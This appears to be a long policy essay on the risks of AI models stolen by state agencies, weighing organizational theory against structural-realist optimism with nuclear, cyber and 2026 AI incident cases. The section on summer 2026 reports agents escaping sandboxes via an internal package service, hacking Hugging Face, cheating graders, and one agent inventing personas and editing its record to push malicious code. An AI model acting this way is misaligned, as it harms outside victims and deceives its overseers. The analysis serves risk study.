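Secrecy and delegation carry over best to a stolen AI model. The thief must hide the program, and models that act as agents are useful because their owners can delegate many-step tasks to them without approving each step. Poverty matters differently, since a state short of chips will be reluctant to use them to monitor the model. The short warning times between neighbors have no close equivalent, except perhaps when agents attack and defend networks faster than people can follow.

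### Organizations that seldom fail

Some researchers think Perrow and Sagan are too gloomy. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor can stop a landing by reporting an obstruction. Authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, then returns to the usual chain of command. This partly answers Perrow's dilemma about central and local control.

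The American submarine force shows that a military organization can learn from disaster. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the Navy introduced a strict program for certifying every part that keeps seawater out, and it has never lost a certified submarine. Admiral Hyman Rickover's nuclear propulsion office also supervised reactor safety for decades with unusual independence from the ships' commanders. The Navy's success therefore depended partly on the kind of checks Sagan wanted.

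The two schools disagree partly about how to interpret a near-accident. An optimist can say that something or someone prevented a disaster in each of the 1962 cases, but the Tampa alarm ended because no missile hit Florida, not because a safeguard worked. The flight deck is also an unusually good place to learn, since crews land aircraft every day and see their mistakes at once. An agency's staff would also make many small, visible mistakes with an AI model, and could learn from them if nobody punished them for speaking up. But they would have less chance to gain experience if a new model replaced the old one every few months.

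### EternalBlue

The NSA found a flaw in Windows file sharing and wrote a program called EternalBlue to exploit it. The program let an intruder run code on someone else's machine without a password. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and that officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. They kept it secret because EternalBlue was producing valuable intelligence.

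In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. How the group got them is still not publicly known. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which on March 14, 2017 fixed the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. The group published EternalBlue a month later. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of some NSA tools a year before the leak.

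On May 12, 2017, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, slowed it by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

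Russian military intelligence then released NotPetya on June 27, hiding it in an update to accounting software widely used in Ukraine. NotPetya combined EternalBlue with stolen passwords, so it could also reach computers whose owners had installed Microsoft's fix. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and even hit Russian firms. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

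The NSA had the expertise it needed, and its officials foresaw the danger and accepted it. Most of the people who suffered had no say, since the White House did not publish its rules for such decisions until that November. Hospitals and shipping companies could at least protect themselves by installing the fix, but if an AI model were stolen from an agency, no update could disable the copies.

### Software its users did not design

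Intelligence agencies write many of their own hacking tools, but armed forces usually buy software from contractors. Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that this affects military accidents more than the debate between Perrow's followers and the high-reliability school suggests. Both schools concentrate on how the military runs a system after receiving it, while Ding looks at its development, when contractors decide what the software will do and its future operators have little influence. Under the "waterfall" method, which American defense contractors long followed, developers go from requirements to design to coding to testing, and operators mostly comment at the end, when changes are expensive.

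In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending toward them. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, RCA, had fought for a display that would show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He lost, so sailors had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change during combat. The Navy's 153-page investigation mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. This fits Sagan's account of blame, except that the investigation protected the contractor as well as senior officials.

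The Patriot air defense system had a more avoidable failure. In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The system's clock drifted gradually as the computer ran, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. Technical specialists knew of the fault and had written a fix, but did not hurry to install it because they assumed that crews would restart the computer often. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, three of the Patriot's 12 engagements involved friendly aircraft, and its missiles killed three airmen. Earlier exercises had shown that the system was bad at telling friends from enemies.

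For contrast, Ding describes software that Kessel Run, an Air Force unit, developed in close contact with its users and that performed better in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. He chose cases that others had used to illustrate the rival theories, so the test is fairly hard, but the cases are few and all American.

Patriot crews could complain to the Army, which could complain to the contractor, but someone who steals a model cannot ask its developer anything. The developer may discover a dangerous fault and publish a warning, but if the fix is a new version of the model, the thief will have to steal that version too.

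### What AI agents did in the summer of 2026

In May and June 2026 OpenAI trained several research models that it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents were supposed to work alone and offline, in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. They could install software only through an internal service, Artifactory. On May 12 an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and agents gradually turned the service into a message board. They also exploited it to send requests to the internet.

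An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders handling an outage of the service in early July did not know about the board or its importance. They rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had made a new board. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for solutions to a hacking test. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its agents to the break-in.

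Perrow's theory explains only part of this incident. The system was complex, since a software store unexpectedly became a message board. But it was not tightly coupled for most of the time, because 68 days passed between the first note and the alert. Information failed to flow between teams, which is closer to Sagan's concern.

Much of the agents' effort was also pointless. About 93 percent of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they continued because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

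The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported a similar experience in its *Incident Report* (2026). Its researchers gave models a difficult hacking exercise 122 times, with internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

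In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Some agents had been given instructions that wrongly led them to think the exercise had no solution within the rules, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It is still unsure how well the agents understood that their targets were real.

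Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on July 30. It later explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Claude models had broken into real computer systems because a mistake in an outside contractor's test environment gave them internet access.

### Whether a secret program would disclose or pause

OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute all told the public what had happened, though some were under more pressure to do so than others. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, five days before OpenAI acknowledged its role, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. Anthropic had more choice, because two of its three victims had not noticed anything until it contacted them.

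OpenAI also let two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the incident, but asked them to look only at July 7–13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning sign in late May. The two organizations wrote a 91-page analysis. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

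OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI still had its largest planned training runs on hold in mid-August and said that the new security measures had come at "great cost". Some Astra training continued, but many other jobs waited until OpenAI could move them to safer systems. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, and Reuters reported that it suspended outside cyber tests for about as long. These pauses were short and partial, but the two companies are fierce competitors and no law forced them to accept the delay.

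A secret program would almost certainly not disclose such an incident, since it would have to admit to having a stolen model. Secrecy could turn an accident into an international crisis. If agents running on a Chinese or Russian intelligence service's computers broke into an American company without orders, investigators would take it for an attack by that service. Its government could not give the true explanation, and American officials might not believe it anyway.

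Pausing is more likely because an agent loose on the internet could expose the program. This risk gives an intelligence service its own reason to keep agents contained, and it may be better than a company at isolating networks. But a service that wants to use the model for hacking must eventually connect it to the outside world. A program whose leaders fear falling behind may also restart before anyone understands what went wrong, as OpenAI did in July.

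### Safeguards, expertise and scrutiny

The dangers of a stolen model in an agency's hands come from three different deficiencies, which call for different remedies.

The most obvious problem is missing safeguards. In the OpenAI and AISI tests, staff weakened the models' safeguards to find out what the models could do. That was a special condition for testing, but a unit using a stolen model to attack networks would normally work that way. An agency could build its own controls, such as programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI is devoting significantly more computing power to these monitors, and an agency with few chips would have to take that power away from its hackers.

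Missing expertise is harder to fix. OpenAI found part of the cause by reviewing its training records, which showed that cheating and unauthorized communication had increased during a particular run. A thief with only the weights has no such records to review. Even Anthropic, which developed its own models, admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe, and a thief would probably know less than the developers did.

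Without scrutiny, nobody outside the program can notice a problem and make the owner deal with it. In the British case, people unconnected to the test protected the software project. Such people would also encounter a secret program's agents and might stop some of them, but they would not know whom to tell. Inside the program, officials who fear blame may not pass on bad news. The radiation doses of Soviet plutonium workers show how much harm can build up when nobody is free to object.

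A made-up example shows how these deficiencies combine. Suppose a model attempts 100 harmful actions in a year. Safeguards block 80, expert staff catch half of the remaining 20, and outsiders discover half of the rest in time, so five succeed. Without expertise or without scrutiny, ten would succeed, and without safeguards 25 would. With none of the three, all 100 would. Secrecy is especially damaging because it keeps out both independent experts and critics, which weakens two of the protections.

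### What armed forces say about speed and control

The Pentagon's current AI policy puts speed first. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, and he may have meant agreement among offices as well as AI that does what its users intend. He also told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war".

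Hegseth ordered the department to make the newest AI models available to its users within 30 days of public release. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying of obstacles such as testing requirements, "we are blowing up these barriers". Managers must report how quickly they deploy AI, and will compete for money based largely on how much the AI is used and how it affects missions. This invites the goal displacement that Sagan described, since a program that takes three months to find a dangerous fault will look worse than one that never tests for faults.

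The Pentagon has internal checks on how quickly it fields new systems, including an independent office for operational testing that Congress created in 1983. The office's last two directors warned in War on the Rocks (2025) about the risks of fielding software without rigorous testing, a few months after Hegseth had cut its staff by about half. Both armed services committees, however, put provisions on AI governance and model oversight in their 2026 defense bills, according to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. American forces still have these checks, but a small program that holds a stolen foreign model would probably have far fewer.

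Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says that militaries are often conservative about adopting new technology, and that overconfidence is most likely early on, when people expect more of a technology than it can do. Writing mainly about nuclear forces, he argues that states confident that their weapons would survive an attack are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. States with more vulnerable weapons could therefore be less careful about AI safety. Horowitz notes that China, France, Britain and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. His list does not include Russia or North Korea, either of which could hold a stolen model.

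Chinese military writers seem more worried about losing control than Hegseth does. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found many writers who doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for war. In a 2021 position paper to the United Nations, the Chinese government said that weapons must stay under human control. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

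This caution is evidence against assuming that the PLA would be reckless with a stolen model, but governments write position papers partly for foreign audiences, and China did not endorse the guidelines for military AI that about 60 countries supported at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The Party also has its own reason to fear an AI that disobeys, and a model that followed orders perfectly would relieve that fear without being safe for anyone else. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, suggested in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that an army struggling to recruit skilled people may be more willing to let machines do their work.

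## What the organizational view adds to structural-realist optimism

Chinese military writers' doubts about AI are roughly what a structural realist would expect. A state that wants to survive should not want weapons it cannot control, whatever its form of government. Waltz's reasoning about nuclear weapons extends fairly easily to stolen AI models, though he did not write about them, and several writers on AI have defended parts of the extended argument.

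### The optimist case, premise by premise

The case for optimism has three premises and a conclusion:

1. States want above all to survive.
2. They can plainly see the dangers of a war between great powers and of an AI model that nobody controls.
3. Theft keeps rivals close, because a state that falls behind can copy the leader's model.
4. So no state gains enough from a lead to attack, and none looks dangerous enough for a rival to attack it.

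No single writer seems to hold every part of this view. The best source for its parts is *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. Its six main contributors disagree a good deal.

James Fearon, whose model of preventive war appeared earlier, makes the strongest argument that a lead in AI would not be worth a war. In his chapter he argues that to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, AGI would have to provide either a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense. An attacker striking first would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and buried warheads all at once, using a plan that nobody could test. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks,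 or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make an invasion too dangerous. Fearon infers that even explosive economic growth would not let one nuclear state conquer another.

This supports only part of the optimist case. Fearon's argument covers only states with well-hidden nuclear weapons, and only the threat of invasion, not sabotage. He writes that he has no considered view on the danger of AI systems that act on their own.

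Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, addresses that danger. He thinks neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI. He also thinks companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state hackers, so he expects other states to stay close behind the United States. Rendall and his co-authors mention a similar view, that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Parity may remove a reason to attack, but Brundage still expects international crises, possibly including an attack to stop a rival's program, because close competition tempts everyone to cut corners on safety.

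Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also expect no substantial gap between the major powers. They think a state with a temporary lead would be too unsure of how large the lead was, and how long it would last, to try anything dramatic. Sarah Kreps sees uncertainty as the main danger. She argues that states are most likely to misjudge one another during a long, murky period before AGI arrives, and that faster progress would be safer if rivals could observe it. Both claims can be true, since RAND's earlier work found that uncertainty can restrain leaders or push them to act.

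Karl Mueller of RAND comes closest to Waltz's general attitude. He points out that deterrence usually succeeds, and sees no clear reason for it to work less well in disputes over AI unless leaders come to believe AI makes the world much more dangerous. Mueller also suggests that China might be content to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and then putting the technology to better use. Attacking American laboratories would then be counterproductive, and spying on them would be a priority.

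In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, argues that superintelligence will come in many small steps and at different times in different fields. If so, no single moment would offer one side complete dominance. He adds that most reports on Chinese officials' thinking find no fear of an approaching defeat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who predict mutual sabotage, are not among the optimists, and neither are Katzke and Futerman.

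### What the organizational view disputes

Sagan does not deny that states want to survive, and Knopf (2002) notes in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* that pessimists in general agree no state will deliberately seek a nuclear war. Organization theory does not make Fearon's hidden submarines easier to find, but it gives a reason to worry that officers will overestimate their chances of finding them. Fearon himself writes that how quickly a state repairs a weakened deterrent will depend on "many political and organizational circumstances".

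The organizational view challenges the premise that states see the dangers plainly. Knopf asks the optimists why, if the costs of nuclear war are so obvious, they do not persuade most states to avoid nuclear weapons altogether. The same question applies to the theft of AI models, because a government that clearly saw the danger of an uncontrolled model would hesitate to run one without the developer's safeguards or staff. An optimist can reasonably answer that doing without the model seems more dangerous still, but this means that the government has weighed one danger against another, probably using estimates from the agency that wants the model.

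The premise that theft keeps rivals close also needs qualifying. Copying a model is much easier than building one, but Fearon stresses that turning a good idea for a weapon into a working one still takes factories and thousands of small decisions by people with different interests and information. Two states with identical weights could therefore get very different amounts of power from them.

Even real parity may not make a state cautious. The National Interest's reviewer notes that Soviet foreign policy hardened soon after the Soviet Union broke the American nuclear monopoly in 1949. Knopf describes the "stability-instability paradox", in which confidence that nuclear weapons prevent a big war makes small ones seem safe. Pakistani officials thought their tests would stop India from using its larger army, and Indian officials later said the same weapons left room for a limited war. After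 Kargil, Waltz accepted that nuclear states may fight limited wars, but held that fear of escalation would keep them limited. Even if that fear limited a dispute over AI, it would leave plenty of room for sabotage, which Mueller thinks is hard to deter when the attacker expects to stay hidden.

### Control, time and reporting

Organization theory adds three variables to the structural account: who controls the agency, how long the transition lasts, and whether people report failures.

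India and Pakistan are a useful comparison because they were rivals that controlled their nuclear weapons very differently. *Lessons for Proliferation Scholarship in South Asia* (Karl 2001) describes an Indian program run by civilians and scientists. As of 2001, Indian military units had not rehearsed the nuclear operations they might have to carry out. Pakistan's army ran its program, and no civilian leader had reportedly ever gained access to the main facility at Kahuta. Yet both countries said they wanted only a minimum deterrent and apparently kept warheads apart from missiles.

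That similarity favors Waltz, though shortage of money may explain some of it. Outside pressure seems to have shaped the arsenals, while domestic control seems to have mattered more for what leaders knew about the use of force. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, for example, may not have been fully informed about the operations that led to the Kargil war. *Rethinking Command and Control* (2015) also attributes insecurity to posture, meaning how a state deploys its weapons and plans to use them, rather than to the spread of the weapons.

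Structural realists give some weight to time, since Waltz preferred a slow spread of nuclear weapons to a fast one. But a long transition period also gives a military organization more chances to argue for war. Suppose a military staff proposes a preventive strike once a year, and each proposal has a 2 percent chance of approval. The chance that a leader will approve at least one is about 4 percent over two years and 17 percent over nine, the length of the American debate from 1945 to 1954. A longer period also gives critics time to find mistakes, as RAND's analysts did with the Strategic Air Command's bases. So Kreps's preference for speed is right for some states and Brundage's fear of it is right for others, depending on whether a program has critics who could use the time.

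Reporting matters because leaders can only respond to dangers they hear about. Waltz's argument depends on leaders being sensitive to harmful consequences, and in the nuclear case they already know the main one. With AI, they may first learn of a particular danger from an incident inside their own program.

### Where the two views predict different things

| Case | What a structural realist would expect | What an organization theorist would expect |
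|---|---|---|
| A state discovers that a rival has copied its best model | It tightens security and lives with a stronger rival, since a strike cannot erase the copies | The air force offers a strike, the agency that lost the model plays down the loss, and much depends on who briefs the leader |
| A secret program's agents nearly cause a disaster | The program pauses until it has fixed the cause | Staff report late or not at all, managers blame an operator, and work resumes too soon |
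| The leading state's advantage is shrinking | It accepts parity, because its nuclear weapons still protect it | Officers press for action while the advantage lasts |
| An agency gets chips for 100 times as many copies | It expands only as fast as it can supervise them | It expands first and improves supervision after a failure |

The United States has already faced a shrinking lead with nuclear weapons. Its officers pressed for preventive action, as Sagan's theory predicts, but Truman and Eisenhower refused, as Waltz would have expected. A structural realist could reasonably say that only the final decision matters.

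That answer is much weaker for the near-disaster and the extra chips. A head of government would have to approve a missile strike, but probably not the number of copies an agency runs or the restart of a program after a fault. Optimism is therefore most convincing about decisions that reach the head of government, while organizational bias probably matters most in decisions that look routine to the people making them.

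The case of the discovered theft falls in between, because sabotage needs fewer people's approval than bombing. The organizational view therefore gives more reason to expect secret retaliation than open war.

### Small programs are simpler to control

Among the optimists who replied to Sagan, Jordan Seng argued in *Less Is More* (1997) that many of the problems Sagan found were specific to large arsenals. The superpowers had thousands of weapons, spread among many commands and ready to fire quickly. A minor nuclear state would have a few weapons controlled by a small group. It could hide them, so its leaders would have less need to fire early or to let junior officers decide when to fire.

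Karl reports similar reasoning about South Asia. A country without an advanced warning system cannot receive a false alarm from one, and simple forces have fewer parts that can fail. By the mid-1990s, at least three Indian agencies had to cooperate to assemble a warhead, which made unauthorized use difficult.

This reply fits an intelligence service that runs a few copies of a stolen model in its own building. A small staff might know the system well and report directly to the chief. But the small arsenals were safe largely because they were left alone. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* reduces a state's choice of command system to when to remove the controls that prevent use. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) India could wait until a crisis to remove them, because an unassembled bomb can still deter an enemy. A model does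 no work until someone switches it on, so its owner has to remove many of the controls on the first day.

A program with a small staff can still produce a lot of activity. If 100 copies of a model each take 1,000 actions a day, and 20 people can each review 500, the staff will see a tenth of what the model does. They could automate the rest of the review, but they would then have to trust another system that they may not fully understand.

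Small programs can also be badly run. When V. P. Singh became India's prime minister in 1989, he was appalled to find no formal procedure for deciding how to respond if an attack destroyed Delhi. Karl describes the safety culture of India's Atomic Energy Commission as notoriously poor, and says the government had recently exempted reactors producing weapons material from independent safety review. Even a program small enough for its chief to control can be dangerous if nobody outside it can correct the chief.

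### New possessors learn

Waltz thought new nuclear states would learn to manage their weapons as the old ones had. He found it odd that so many people expected an unhappy nuclear future after a peaceful nuclear past. Karl's evidence suggests that newcomers can also learn from other countries' mistakes. Indian leaders said they did not need the huge arsenals of the Cold War, and their foreign minister said that retaliation had to be effective but not instantaneous. A country that plans to retaliate slowly has time to check whether a warning is false.

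Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies the control of nuclear weapons, replied that secrecy hinders learning. Karl quotes his warning that the leaders of a secret program "may have grave misconceptions about what their arsenals can and cannot do". Pessimists cite Israel's reported confusion and haste in arming its nuclear weapons during the 1973 war to argue that a force that has never practiced openly may have to improvise in a crisis.

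Learning should be easier with AI than with nuclear weapons, because people use models every day, whereas nobody has tested nuclear war plans by fighting a nuclear war. An intelligence service could also learn a great deal from the reports that OpenAI and AISI published on their 2026 incidents, without admitting that it had a stolen model.

Still, such reports will not cover faults that the thief introduces by retraining the model. Catching those faults depends largely on whether the staff can discuss failures with one another. If programmers, hackers and the analysts who use the model work in separate compartments, each group may see one odd event a month and treat it as a fluke, even though the three events have a common cause.

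### Fear disciplines organizations

In his book with Sagan, Waltz argued that fear of accidents helps prevent them. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could control everything his forces did. Waltz thought fear of losing control led them to end the crisis quickly. He also expected that if a nuclear war began, a few explosions would probably sober everyone enough to stop it. The National Interest's reviewer thought it just as likely that the country hit would strike back in kind.

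Fear is probably the best of the replies for nuclear weapons, because everyone from the president to the missile crew knows what a bomb does. It works less well for AI, because people may not agree that anything frightening has happened. If a stolen model sends files to an unknown server, it might have exceeded its instructions, but a foreign hacker might also have taken over the machine, the developer might have planted the behavior, or someone might have misconfigured the software. Security officers have spent their careers looking for spies and will probably look for one first. If they find nothing, they may let the program continue without asking whether the model acted on its own.

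A nuclear accident would be unmistakable by comparison, though a nuclear false alarm can be just as hard to interpret. While preparing its nuclear tests in May 1998, Pakistan became concerned that India was about to attack its nuclear facilities. It put its forces on high alert, armed aircraft and moved its tests forward by a day. American officials quickly discounted the danger, and Karl notes that Pakistan may have invented the warning to deflect criticism of its tests.

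Fear also does not always make people careful, as the radiation doses in Beria's nuclear project showed. Fear improves safety when people can admit mistakes, a condition that most accounts of high-reliability organizations also include.

Daily use makes the habit of reporting incidents especially important. A program with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious incident each day has about a 31 percent chance of at least one in ten years. Most such incidents would be survivable, which gives optimists their best argument about AI, because an organization might learn from small failures before it has a large one. But an organization that does not learn from them may become more confident each time nothing terrible follows.

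### Does organization theory predict enough?

The strongest objection to the organizational view is that it explains past failures well but rarely shows how likely they were. Waltz made this complaint in 1981, before Sagan had written his version of the argument, when he wrote that predictions of nuclear danger "point less to likelihoods and more to dangers that we can all imagine".

The theory is also flexible enough to fit opposite results. It explains both why the Air Force wanted more nuclear missiles and why the Navy did not want submarines to carry them. If an agency hides an accident, a theorist can cite fear of blame, and if it reports the accident, a theorist can cite unusual leadership or outside checks. Fearon objects similarly to some writing about AGI. He argues that we can no longer discuss policy sensibly if we may imagine any ability that physics allows, and he calls this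 "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. Pessimists about organizations could likewise invent a new bias for every occasion.

The pessimists' definite predictions have fared poorly. Karl (1996), in *Does nuclear proliferation really matter?*, tested theories of proliferation on the Soviet-Chinese and Indian-Pakistani rivalries. Knopf explains that Karl considered these good tests because the Soviet-Chinese border fighting of 1969 should have been an easy case for pessimists and South Asia a hard one for optimists. Neither rivalry led to nuclear war. By 2001 Karl had also noted that pessimists would have expected Pakistan, the weaker side, to test first, and both countries to deploy weapons quickly. Instead, India tested first, and three years later neither country appeared to have deployed nuclear-armed forces in the field. He concluded that the record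 so far supported the optimists much better.

Feaver answers that a theory can be right nearly all the time and still be a poor guide to policy. If deterrence succeeded 99.5 percent of the time, the theory would belong in the "social science hall of fame", but the remaining cases could be catastrophic. If that were the success rate per crisis, the chance of at least one failure in a hundred crises would be 39 percent.

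This is a good answer to anyone who claims nuclear peace is certain, but it does not show that organizations are likely to fail. If the chance of failure were 1 in 100,000 per crisis, a hundred crises would carry a risk of only about 0.1 percent. Organization theory does not establish which number is closer to the truth, and the difference matters a great deal. Feaver claimed only that the evidence does not let us rule out preventive strikes.

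Knopf suggests treating the two theories as complementary. Most governments behave roughly rationally most of the time, and organizational biases help explain the exceptions. This seems right, and it fits the evidence better than a general theory that armed forces cause wars. But it also means that the organizational view is much more useful for predicting where an AI program is likely to go wrong, such as in reporting or supervision, than for predicting whether a war is coming.

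### Evidence that would separate them

Knopf thought evidence could not yet settle the nuclear debate because the debate concerned a rare event that had not happened. AI should be easier to study because agencies will have many ordinary failures long before anyone can measure the risk of a catastrophe.

The most useful comparison would be between two agencies of the same government that run similar models for similar work. They face the same foreign enemies, so a structural realist has little reason to expect one to be much more careful than the other. If a military cyber unit hid accidents far more often than a civilian laboratory did, foreign threats could not easily explain the difference, but training, supervision or rules about blame might.

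Even a few incidents could be informative. Suppose, for illustration, that structural realists expect 90 percent of serious incidents to reach someone with the power to stop the program, and organization theorists expect 50 percent. If only two of five incidents got that far, that result would be about 39 times as likely under the organizational estimate as under the realist one. The public record could not provide a fair sample, however, because we hear mostly about failures that organizations or their victims disclose. Inspectors with access to the program's files could get a much better count.

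A discovered theft would be another test. Historians would want to know who told the leader, how large a loss the agency reported, what options the armed forces offered, and whether anyone explained that the copies would survive a strike. If every agency gave the same cautious advice, that would count against Sagan's view even if the leader then attacked. If the leader held back after the armed forces pressed for a strike, both sides could claim support, as they can for the Eisenhower years.

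The strongest evidence against the organizational view would be a secret program that reported a near-accident to its political leaders without outside pressure, stopped, and resumed only after finding the cause. The optimists' view would be weakened most if a program continued after its political leaders knew they might lose control of the AI. If the leaders never heard of the problem, that would undercut the assumption that states see the danger clearly, but it wouldn't show whether they would have acted on it.

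Governments could stage harmless faults instead of waiting decades for the files to open. They could, for example, make a model seem to contact an outside server and time how long the news takes to reach someone who can stop the model. Officers who expected a drill would do better than usual, so inspectors would have to give no warning. Inspectors would also need to repeat the drills after each change of model or staff, because one good result could easily be luck.
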